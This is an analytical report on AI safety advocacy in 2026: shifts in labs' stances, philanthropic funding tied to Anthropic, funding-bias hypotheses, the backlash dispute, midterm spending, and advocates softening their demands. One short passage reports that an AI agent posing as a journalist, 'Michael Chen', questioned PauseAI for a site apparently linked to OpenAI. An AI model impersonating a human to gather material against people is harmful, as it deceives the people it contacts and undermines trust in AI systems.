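On 4 December Anthropic also gave up some secrecy. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the record of the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text before later training turns them into assistants. OpenAI's chief scientist had released the equivalent figures in November and proposed that labs agree not to pass certain levels until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Labs rarely share such data, which could help competitors, but a good record also impresses investors. A limit based on loss alone would also restrict the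 companies fairly little, because loss does not reflect the later stage of training. A lab could keep its pretraining within the limit and still make its models more capable.

### Google and Meta over the same months

Google and Meta had access to most of the same public evidence and faced the same government, but they changed their stance much less. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an AI standards body in mid-July (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). Three weeks later he left that role in a restructuring that followed model delays and prominent departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). On the day "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for giving everyone "personal superintelligence", presenting wide access as protection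 against a few companies and governments controlling the future (Axios, 2026, *AI's manifesto war*).

Neither company is known to have endorsed the statement. In September, Anthropic became only the second leading lab, after OpenAI, to disclose a training pause. Public evidence alone therefore can't explain why some companies changed their stance and others did not. Their leaders must have interpreted that evidence differently, had private evidence, or had different interests.

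The companies' finances only partly fit the interest-based explanation. Google and Meta are already listed and earn most of their money from advertising, while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to persuade investors that they could manage a dangerous technology. But in June Fortune counted three main labs with listings ahead of them. The third was presumably xAI, whose employees were absent from the statement, so a coming listing evidently doesn't make every lab call for a slowdown.

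Worried employees could also explain the difference. Anthropic's staff signed at the highest rate, followed by OpenAI's and then Google DeepMind's, and the companies' willingness to slow down roughly follows that order. OpenAI's staff complained before the company changed its policy on the Illinois bills, which suggests that pressure from employees mattered. But Anthropic had asked for the option to pause almost two months before its employees signed anything, so they may have been following their leaders.

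## Tracing money from funders to advocacy groups

Most AI safety non-profits depend on a few rich donors, some of whom own shares in Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, could change their stance without a donor's permission. If funding largely determines what people advocate, groups with the same funder should advocate similar policies, and a group should change its positions when its funder changes.

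American disclosure rules make it easier to trace this money from the giver than from the recipient. A private foundation must list its grants in a public tax return, and a super PAC must name its donors. But the public copy of a charity's return leaves out its donors' names, and a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that may campaign, generally doesn't have to name its donors. ControlAI is British and PauseAI began in the Netherlands, so these rules don't cover all of their income. Gifts to them become public mainly when the donor or the group chooses to disclose them.

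### The main funders

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that the couple have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving. Much of that money went to causes such as global health. In AI, Coefficient Giving paid $55 million to launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute, in 2019. It also granted $36 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety group, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

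Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, provides most of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes. In late 2025 the fund offered to match the first $1.6 million that MIRI raised from other donors. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Most of the institute's money comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who gave it tokens worth about $665 million in 2021.

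Anthropic's shareholders could soon give far more than any of these funders. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At the company's May 2026 valuation, the 5% alone would be worth about $48 billion. The Next Web reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. His organisation is preparing for this and now invites donors who want to give over $250,000 a year to join its funds, one of which is for AI safety, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*

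| Funder | Where its money comes from | Some AI recipients | Tie to a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | Redwood Research, the Georgetown institute, MIRI (until about 2021) | Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Tallinn | MIRI | Tallinn invested in Anthropic |
| Future of Life Institute | Mainly Buterin's 2021 gift | The Tarbell Center, which trains AI journalists | Tallinn is a co-founder |
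| Anthropic | Customers and investors | Public First Action, a political non-profit | It is a frontier lab |
| Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Venture capital and OpenAI | Leading the Future | Brockman is OpenAI's president |

### How close the funders are to Anthropic

Critics say that the people who finance AI safety are tied to Anthropic, and this is largely true. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Moskovitz also served as a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, according to a New York Times article quoted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

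Personal ties between Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Anthropic's leaders predate Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei was one of its own technical advisers and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was already engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president. He and Carlsmith have since joined Anthropic.

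According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Bass (2026), a hostile commentator on X, put the stake's value at over $7.7 billion about 16 months later. That is plausible, because Anthropic's valuation rose almost 16-fold, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. The stake would have grown somewhat less than that, because shares issued to new investors would have diluted it.

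Since the transfer, Moskovitz's foundation gains when Anthropic's value rises, though he no longer does personally, and the foundation then has more to give to AI safety groups. Coefficient Giving requires employees who investigate or recommend grants to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might cause a conflict. That may stop someone from steering money to a friend, but it can't remove a conflict that comes from the main donor's endowment.

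Critics disagree about how the conflict of interest affects grantees. Bass thinks it makes them exaggerate the danger of AI, which helps Anthropic with marketing and regulatory capture. Campaigners for a halt worry that it makes them too gentle with Anthropic. Both can be true if the grantees support rules that Anthropic could easily meet. But a funder who wanted to protect Anthropic shares would have little reason to pay for a campaign to stop frontier AI development, because a halt would destroy much of the shares' value.

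### Three ways money could shape advocacy

Funders may choose groups that already agree with them. For example, a donor who favours transparency laws might read ten proposals and fund the three that promise to promote them. Nobody at those three groups would have changed their mind, and the donor's beliefs about alignment may explain the choice. To check for this, researchers need to know which policies each group wanted before its first grant and which policies the rejected applicants wanted.

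Grantees may also adjust what they say and do to suit their funders. A director who needs a grant renewed might cut a sentence about halting AI from a report, or decide not to start a project that could lead to such a statement. If this happens, a group's stance should move towards a new funder's and drift back after the funder leaves, while similar groups with other donors do not change. Drafts, emails and the accounts of former staff would be better evidence, because a group can adjust without changing its official position.

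The third possibility is that groups with views unwelcome to funders grow more slowly. Suppose a field has ten groups with ten staff each, and five of them want a halt. A large funder prefers the other five, which grow by 30% a year, while those that want a halt grow by 5%. After five years the preferred groups employ about 186 people and the others about 64, so the share of staff at groups that want a halt has fallen from 50% to 26%, again without anyone changing their mind or softening a report. An analyst who looked only at today's large organisations would miss this. To detect it, they would need a list of everyone who had applied for money years earlier, including groups that closed.

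| How money works | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Funders choose groups that agree | Groups held their stance before the first grant | A funder knowingly pays groups that want different things |
| Grantees adjust | Stance follows the funder after a grant starts or ends | Grantees publicly oppose what would benefit their funder |
| Dissenting groups fail to grow | Rejected applicants mostly held other views and stayed small | Groups with unwelcome views find other donors and grow |

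We can't tell from an individual advocate's sincerity whether funders are selecting people for their views. Saying that someone's opinions are bought is a claim of adjustment, meaning that they changed their opinions to suit their funders, and this is the hardest of the three to show.

### Hard cases for the funding explanation

Tallinn invested in Anthropic, which builds frontier AI, but he also signed the 2023 call to pause frontier AI development and finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which offered MIRI matching money for its campaign for a halt. If his financial stake determined which groups he supported, he would not fund people who want to shut down the industry he invested in. This evidence isn't conclusive, because he is rich enough to lose his Anthropic shares without much hardship. The fund also relies on a panel of recommenders to help choose recipients, so some of the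 variety in the groups it supports may reflect their views.

Moskovitz is a milder case. His foundation stood to gain billions from Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, yet he has repeatedly posted that Anthropic and AI in general are advancing too fast for society to control, according to the article Jacobine quotes. He told The New York Times that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety. The posts required little sacrifice from him and didn't stop the listing, but they suggest that holding the shares hasn't made him complacent.

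Grantees with the same funder also differ. Coefficient Giving has supported technical researchers at Redwood, policy analysts at Georgetown and, for several years, MIRI. But its largest grant to MIRI, $7.7 million over two years, came in 2020, when MIRI was still a research institute, so it is poor evidence that Coefficient Giving would pay for a campaign to halt AI.

MIRI received no later grant of comparable size, as the fall in its donations shows, and it turned to campaigning for a halt. This is the closest thing to a test of whether groups change their stance when they lose a funder. The adjustment explanation predicts this shift in a group that no longer has to please a moderate funder.

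But MIRI's staff were already very pessimistic in Bensinger's survey of May 2021, while the two-year grant was still running, so losing the funder did not create their beliefs. It may have removed a reason not to campaign on them. Two cryptocurrency gifts that MIRI announced that same month, $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4.4 million from Buterin, probably mattered more. They made up most of MIRI's unusually high income that year and allowed it to spend years on an unpopular message without anyone's approval. Tallinn's fund offered its match in 2025, when MIRI's position was already well known, so it looks like the fund chose a group it already agreed with.

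Transformer, an AI policy publication, is another hard case. It belongs to the Tarbell Center, which critics attack for taking money from an Anthropic investor. Yet its article *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action, which Anthropic finances, for hiding some of its donors. An outlet trying to please its funders could easily have ignored the subject. But one critical article may also be an easy way to look independent, so a better test would compare how often Transformer criticises Anthropic and OpenAI for similar conduct.

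### How large funding effects are in medicine

Nobody has measured the effect of funding on AI advocacy, but medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies funded by manufacturers with those funded by others. The review was for Cochrane, which collects and assesses medical evidence.

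Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The data on side effects were too uncertain to show a difference. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results less often.

Sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks for bias, and somewhat better on blinding, which means hiding from patients or researchers who received the treatment. Sponsors can still get favourable results in ways these checks don't detect, such as comparing a drug with a weak alternative or leaving bad results unpublished. Anyone looking for a similar effect in AI safety would therefore learn more from the questions funders pay people to study than from errors in their reports.

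The comparison with AI is loose. A drug company sells the product its study tests, whereas most AI safety funders are philanthropists, and those with Anthropic shares could gain or lose from alarm about AI. Medical reviewers can compare many trials of similar treatments, but there is no equivalent for proposals to slow AI. Even in medicine, the ratio does not separate funders' influence on results from their choice of what to study, since companies may choose to test the drugs most likely to work. It does show that a direct commercial interest can noticeably skew a field's results while a large share of independent studies still reach the same conclusion.

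### The September 2026 dispute

The argument over who pays for warnings about AI began before Coxon's resignation in September 2026 but became much louder after it. In August, Briceno (2026) reported for Fox News, in *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, that TIME and The Verge did not tell readers that a non-profit backed by an Anthropic investor was funding some of their reporters. On 17 September, Crozier (2026) alleged more broadly, in the Washington Examiner investigation *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, that Anthropic's allies back the organisations issuing the warnings.

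Bass had made the most elaborate version of this charge three days earlier. He called METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, part of Anthropic's "payroll" and argued that it can't be an independent evaluator because its funders depend on Good Ventures' Anthropic shares. He wrote that the same money pays for journalism about AI risk, so the warnings get louder as Anthropic grows, whatever the facts are.

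Bass is partly right. If a funder's endowment grows 16-fold, the groups it supports can hire more people and publish more, and the public will hear more warnings even if the evidence hasn't changed. But a shared funder several steps away is not an employer, and Bass gave no example of METR softening a finding to benefit Anthropic. He also overlooks the field's history when he claims it can't survive without Anthropic, since MIRI and Open Philanthropy's AI grants both predate the company, and Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook.

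Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) also attacked METR, comparing safety evaluators to the "counter-disinformation" experts it accuses of censoring social media. It pointed out that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half of its funding from the US federal government. If that is a reason for suspicion, it differs from Bass's, because an organisation that depends mainly on the government has less need to please Anthropic's investors.

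The largest totals in circulation are a poor measure of AI funding. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a partisan report from June, credited Coefficient Giving with $3.9 billion in grants and presented them as part of a machine for promoting AI safety. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and animal welfare, so much of that total has nothing to do with AI. The New York Post used the report to argue that "doomers" had spent a fortune, and Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's use of the figures deceptive.

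Johnston (2026) made the counter-charge on 25 September in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*. The article appeared in Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, which campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a doomer cult, criticising METR and linking AI safety to the "woke left". Every line of attack spiked right after Coxon's resignation.

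Johnston concluded that much of the backlash came from people tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. The organizations he named include Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and Innovation Council Action, another industry-linked political group. He also found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, including a few on the left who think safety fears are industry hype. He conceded that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI, so the accusation of a paid campaign applies to both sides.

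His data can't show how much of the backlash the industry caused. He searched for accounts pushing a particular message and then looked at who they were, so he couldn't tell what share of all the critics had ties to the industry. The timing is also ambiguous, because both paid operatives and people who found a viral resignation annoying would respond to it quickly.

In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts disclosed no sponsor, but one named Build American AI, the group affiliated with Leading the Future. Safety groups also recruit popular messengers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI makes videos with YouTube creators and that advocates have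 approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with over 20 million subscribers.

Each side has also accused the other of disguising who is speaking. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that some of President Trump's allies suspect Humans First, a campaign aimed at his supporters, of being an artificial grassroots movement because effective altruists helped found it. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed the campaign's letter asking Trump to have the most powerful models approved before release. In February, PauseAI received questions from a "Michael Chen" at a news site called The Wire by Acutus. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* relays Model Republic's finding that Chen was an AI agent and that the site's ownership appeared to lead back to OpenAI. This apparent link is weaker evidence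 than a payment record, and it doesn't show who at OpenAI, if anyone, knew about the site.

The Tarbell Center had answered the main charge against it a year before. Its director, Cillian Crosson, said that it keeps strict editorial independence from donors and that its fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. In Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tarbell said that attempts to discredit its journalists showed why its funding was needed. The independence Tarbell describes would prevent donors from editing articles, but they could still fund more reporters to cover AI risk, which may matter more.

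The attacks continued in late September, when Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO*, reported an effort by Trump's supporters to make Amodei the face of "doomerism". A month later Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, accused effective altruists of a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Organisations that want a law usually plan how to get it, whatever their motives, so coordination would be evidence of bad faith only if the people involved did not believe what they were saying.

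### Election money

Totals for spending on the 2026 midterm elections can mislead. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculated that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and other political groups. In October, Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million. The first figure is almost four times the second, but Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), using spending records up to 6 November, found that super PACs on the safety side had spent more than those on the industry side.

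| Count | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign Legal Center, September | over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic |
| Curi, October | $48 million | Spending by safety groups and individual donors |
| Gage, November | $44.4 million | Spending by super PACs that want stronger rules or oppose AI industry money |
| Gage, November | $27.9 million | Spending by super PACs that favour light regulation |

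The counts differ partly because groups don't spend all the money they receive. Leading the Future still had more than $31 million at the end of June and over $20 million after the election. The counts also differ because Anthropic, which gave $40 million to Public First Action, is "industry" in one total and a funder of "safety" in another. The Campaign Legal Center also names OpenAI as a donor, despite the company's earlier denial.

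Much of the money on the safety side has little connection to beliefs about alignment. Guardrails Alliance, which had raised $11.7 million by October, draws on teachers' unions as well as tech workers, and Gage describes it as more concerned with who controls AI than with the technology. Donors told Curi they mainly feared that industry money would silence candidates. Leading the Future's fundraising seems to have led some donors to fund its opponents. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, began giving after he saw the group's early fundraising. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 to Public First's super PAC, told Transformer that Leading the Future had motivated him too.

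The election results don't show that the money changed many votes. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the candidates' party probably explains most of these outcomes.

Employees also influenced the funding. Curi reported that Brockman cancelled a second $25 million gift to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, therefore account for two-thirds of what the three main donors contributed. If donors set the group's positions, it should now move towards the two investors' opposition to state regulation and away from the New York law it had come to endorse.

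## Separating what advocates believe from what they tell policymakers

Advocates who ask for too much can lose the attention of officials and donors, so some deliberately ask for less than they think is needed. They might believe that only a halt would be safe but tell a senator that companies should report serious incidents.

An advocate who deliberately softens a message knows what they left out, so a gap between their private beliefs and public position doesn't prove motivated reasoning. The gap is slight evidence against it, because if the job had fully shaped their beliefs, those beliefs would match their public position.

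Access can change what people ask for even if their reasoning is sound. Suppose two advocates both think alignment is very hard. They expect a halt to cut the risk of catastrophe by 50 percentage points and an audit law to cut it by 3, and each has time to push for only one policy. Officials know and trust one advocate, while the other has no contacts.

| Advocate | Demand | Chance of success | Cut in risk if it succeeds | Expected cut |
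|---|---|---|---|---|
| With access | Audit law | 30% | 3 points | 0.9 points |
| With access | Halt | 1% | 50 points | 0.5 points |
| Without access | Audit law | 5% | 3 points | 0.15 points |
| Without access | Halt | 1% | 50 points | 0.5 points |

The advocate with access should ask for audits and the other should ask for a halt, although they agree about alignment. These figures are invented, and different ones could change the choice. If the advocate with access gave a halt a 2% chance, for instance, a halt would become the better demand. Nobody can estimate such small chances reliably, so bias can still affect the choice. An advocate who enjoys meeting ministers may find it easy to believe that a halt is hopeless.

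### Insiders and outsiders

Political scientists have studied this problem in other fields. In a 1978 paper on British politics, Wyn Grant distinguished insider groups from outsider groups. Ministers and civil servants regularly consult insiders, such as the National Farmers' Union, and trust them because they negotiate quietly (Sociology Twynham, *Insider and outsider pressure groups*, 2013). Insiders seek places on policy committees and meetings with ministers, and some help to draft laws, according to tutor2u's *Sunak (and Starmer) court the CBI* (2022). Outsiders lack these contacts and mostly try to mobilise public opinion.

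In return, insiders give up some of their freedom to make radical demands or embarrass the officials they deal with. Beautiful Trouble's *Develop an inside-outside strategy*, a guide for activists, says insiders see compromise as a condition of entry.

Officials may also hear mostly moderate demands without any group having softened its own. An official with time for five meetings will tend to choose groups that want something the official can deliver, and to invite back those that kept the last conversation private. After a few rounds, most of the groups still meeting the official will be moderate, and an observer could mistakenly conclude that access had moderated them.

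Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin (1994), in *Interest Groups and Public Policy*, warned against confusing a group's strategy with its status. ControlAI, for example, uses an insider strategy, briefing politicians in private and helping to draft amendments. But government records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show only about one ministerial meeting with ControlAI, compared with at least 530 with AI companies and their supporters.

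Grant later distinguished outsiders who could become insiders, or had tried and failed, from those who stay outside on principle. A halt campaign's lack of access could therefore have caused its demands or resulted from them. Researchers usually assume that groups with strong access choose insider strategies. Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues (2023) argue in *Challenging the insider outsider approach to advocacy* that a group's choice also depends on its collaborators and how similar their beliefs are.

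Grant thought in *Pressure Politics* (2004) that traditional insiders still had some advantages, but in *Pressure Groups* (2005) explored the argument that outsiders can influence what politicians discuss. An advocate who accepts this argument might demand a halt without expecting to get one.

### Whether politicians will listen to talk of extinction

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's lobbying plan, argued in February 2026 that AI safety organisations avoid talking about extinction because they want to look respectable. He wrote that before the campaign began, many experts told ControlAI that extinction and superintelligence were too far outside the Overton window, the range of ideas accepted in public debate. Some recommended talking about current issues instead. Alfour thinks these experts misjudged the obstacle. Most of the lawmakers ControlAI met had never heard of the danger, and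 he found that persuading them to care was the easiest part.

Alfour blames institutional position for much of this caution. People who fear extinction can invest in Anthropic, join a lab's safety team or work at a think tank that hardly ever mentions extinction to policymakers. He thinks these options are popular partly because they let people avoid upsetting friends in a community closely tied to AI companies. But Alfour's own position may bias him too, because he raises money for ControlAI and has complained that potential funders kept asking why they shouldn't support less controversial projects. He therefore has an interest in concluding that those projects don't work.

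ControlAI's results support part of his argument. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. The campaign had 125 supporters by 5 May, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza), an assessment co-written by members of a group that works with ControlAI. About three staff did the lobbying, and nearly half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed up after a meeting. The campaign gained about 94 supporters a year, roughly twice the rate of Zero Hour, a British climate campaign. ControlAI had also briefed more than 90 US congressional offices by March, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026).

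A commenter on Alfour's post doubted that the signatures meant much. By the commenter's count, only 35 of the 112 supporters sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The commenter looked up five of them and found that one had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing about AI or something about deepfakes, sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, or data centres' effect on the climate. 33 MPs had backed a parliamentary motion criticising AI chatbots, so general dislike of AI could explain much of the support. Another commenter thought that informing politicians might be enough to get a vague statement signed, but not to pass a law that would cost companies a lot of money.

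Alfour replied that he was claiming only that the experts had been wrong about what politicians would listen to. He seems right about that, since a campaign that explicitly warns of extinction has won support from several parties. But lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more receptive than those who ignore the email, and listening to a warning is much easier than voting for a ban.

The statement they signed was also milder than ControlAI's own position, since it does not mention a prohibition. It notes that Nobel laureates and AI company leaders have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) explains that the campaign was meant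 to raise awareness and build a coalition, and that staff turned to the case for a prohibition as lawmakers came to understand the issue.

ControlAI was blunt about the danger but modest in its first request. Analysts should record an advocate's description of the danger separately from the advocate's requests, because an advocate can soften one without softening the other. ControlAI's demands have since grown. It drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that by July, politicians in London increasingly favoured formally recognising AI as a security threat.

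### The case for asking for less

Moderates argue that a partial measure can pass where a stronger one would fail. Much of the argument is about SB 1047, Scott Wiener's California bill, which would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) recalls advising its drafters, some of them his friends, to name the threat of extinction and ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. The bill did neither, and the governor vetoed it after the legislature had weakened it further.

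One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have passed, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. Politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz treated AI regulation as a threat to American competitiveness. Soares thinks they had no reason to see it differently, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for something as mild as annual reports. He admits that he and the drafter each took the veto as support for what they already believed.

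A commenter on Soares's essay replied that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and that the companies and investors who lobbied against it would not have changed sides. Soares didn't really dispute this. He recalled expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate. They disagreed partly about what the bill was for, a question unrelated to how hard alignment is.

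Credibility is another reason for restraint. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, believes the safety community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He worries that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also expects a movement that tries to address everyone's concerns to drop extinction risk from its agenda.

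One researcher who signed the 2023 pause letter now thinks it was somewhat premature, because early calls for a pause may look like crying wolf and use up political will needed for a later one. The researcher expects that the next few years will bring stronger evidence of misalignment and AI systems that can help with alignment research, so a pause of limited length would achieve more then.

Someone who thinks alignment is very hard could sincerely accept all of these arguments, but they also suit anyone who wants to keep their access. Checking whether an advocate's tactics change with the political evidence helps distinguish the two motives. The SB 1047 drafter told Soares that the endorsements for his and Yudkowsky's book were "slightly breaking" the drafter's model of what was acceptable in Washington. Five of the seven national security professionals Soares and Yudkowsky approached had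 praised the book strongly. The drafter still wasn't sure that a bolder bill would have worked in 2023, but this willingness to reconsider suggests that the original caution was at least partly a forecast of what would work.

Some people who sound moderate are saying what they believe. Another commenter, working from a risk of about 25%, said they could not honestly tell people that AI development "should stop" without saying how. They thought a coalition for stopping could make many possible futures much worse, and compared it to the Iranian leftists who campaigned against the Shah but did not control what replaced him.

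### Whether lab researchers should speak out

Many people who fear extinction from AI work at frontier labs, and officials may take their silence about a halt to mean they don't want one. Bagiński and Buteau (2025) argued in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that lab employees who would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race should say so publicly. They also wanted the AI safety community to praise those who speak out and to doubt the motives of those who join a lab and stay quiet.

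Soares took their side in the comments. He thinks policymakers are unsure whether the race to superintelligence is real and dangerous, partly because lab staff never tell them that the world would be better off without it. He wants employees to go beyond warning of "lots of risk" and say that they would like governments to shut down every company in the race, including their own, and that they take part only because others are allowed to. He said that several elected officials had noticed that employees don't say this.

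Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, declined to make one. He does not think alignment is so hard that every plan within the current approach is doomed, and he thinks a ban is politically unrealistic and would probably be implemented badly. He asked critics to remember that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis" before concluding that he was corrupt.

Nanda had tactical reasons too. He doubted that a handful of safety researchers would make any difference when Hinton had already spoken out, and said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, joined in. If people did notice, senior managers might see safety researchers as troublemakers, which would make it harder for him to persuade them to use safer techniques. Soares answered that even 12 respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Nanda liked that aim but thought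 internal memos would achieve it better.

The next year, more than 1,200 lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". That is far more than the 50 in Nanda's forecast, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because the forecast was about calls to shut the labs down and the statement asked only for preparation.

Comments under Bagiński and Buteau's post show why silence is hard to interpret. An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and was about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be an improvement. The employee was not campaigning for one in 2025 and preferred to prepare for a push once there was more public support or a serious warning sign. An OpenAI employee opposed a pause and thought the chance of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny. If neither had commented,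 an outsider would have seen two lab employees who weren't asking for a halt, and might have assumed they agreed.

Fear can also keep people quiet, even without non-disparagement agreements. A former OpenAI employee described a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while there, though in hindsight they often had nothing concrete to fear. For a while they hardly cared whether they left OpenAI, but they were still scared of making someone angry enough to fire them.

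Bagiński and Buteau also argue that a lab gradually changes the people who join it, and that keeping their views private makes this almost certain. If so, an employee who spends years softening their message for strategic reasons could come to believe it. An analyst who then found no gap between the employee's beliefs and stated position would wrongly conclude that there had never been one.

### Evidence of softened messages

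The most direct evidence comes from people who describe holding back. Nanda said that large companies let employees speak to journalists partly because they trust those employees to be careful, and that communications departments often require the right to edit podcasts. He said that he avoids some topics but says only what he believes to be true, and he accepted that people may draw wrong conclusions from a recent interview if they think he was speaking freely. A commenter on Soares's essay complained that people who would like AI development to stop often tell outsiders only that stopping is a naive strategy. Another commenter replied that they had sometimes made this mistake.

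Soares also describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. They still softened their message, and the boldest suggestion anyone made was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a bigger worry, and that the process could start in as little as three years.

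Politicians also hold back some of their views in public. Soares wrote in mid-2025 that members of Congress had praised his book in private but that none would endorse it publicly. Advocates who rely on officials' public statements to judge what those officials will accept may therefore ask for too little.

Much of this evidence comes from people who think others are too timid, and Soares is not free to share all the details of his private conversations. MIRI also says that many people at more pragmatic organisations agree with it privately but express weaker views in public, which outsiders can't check. The anonymous comments on "Pacing the Frontier" were no more alarmed than the signed ones, which is weak evidence against a large gap between what people at the labs believe and what they say publicly.

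Nobody seems to have measured the gap directly. A survey could ask advocates anonymously which policy they most want, which one they ask officials for, and how likely they think each is to pass. If access leads advocates to ask for less than they want, the difference between the first two answers should be largest among those who regularly meet officials. Advocates whose jobs had changed their beliefs would give the same answer to the first two questions. A journalist with only one question could ask whether an advocate would support a halt if a government proposed it, which removes most of the uncertainty about feasibility.

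### Pressure to sound more alarming

Campaigners who need crowds have reason to make simpler and more dramatic demands, because few people will march for a conditional slowdown. Transformer reported that a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. It argued that hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else does, can attract only a limited number of people.

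Alarming language also has consequences that depend on where a person works. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, hired the video producer John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording. He now runs his own campaign group, so his language can't embarrass an employer, and he still describes AI in very dramatic terms.

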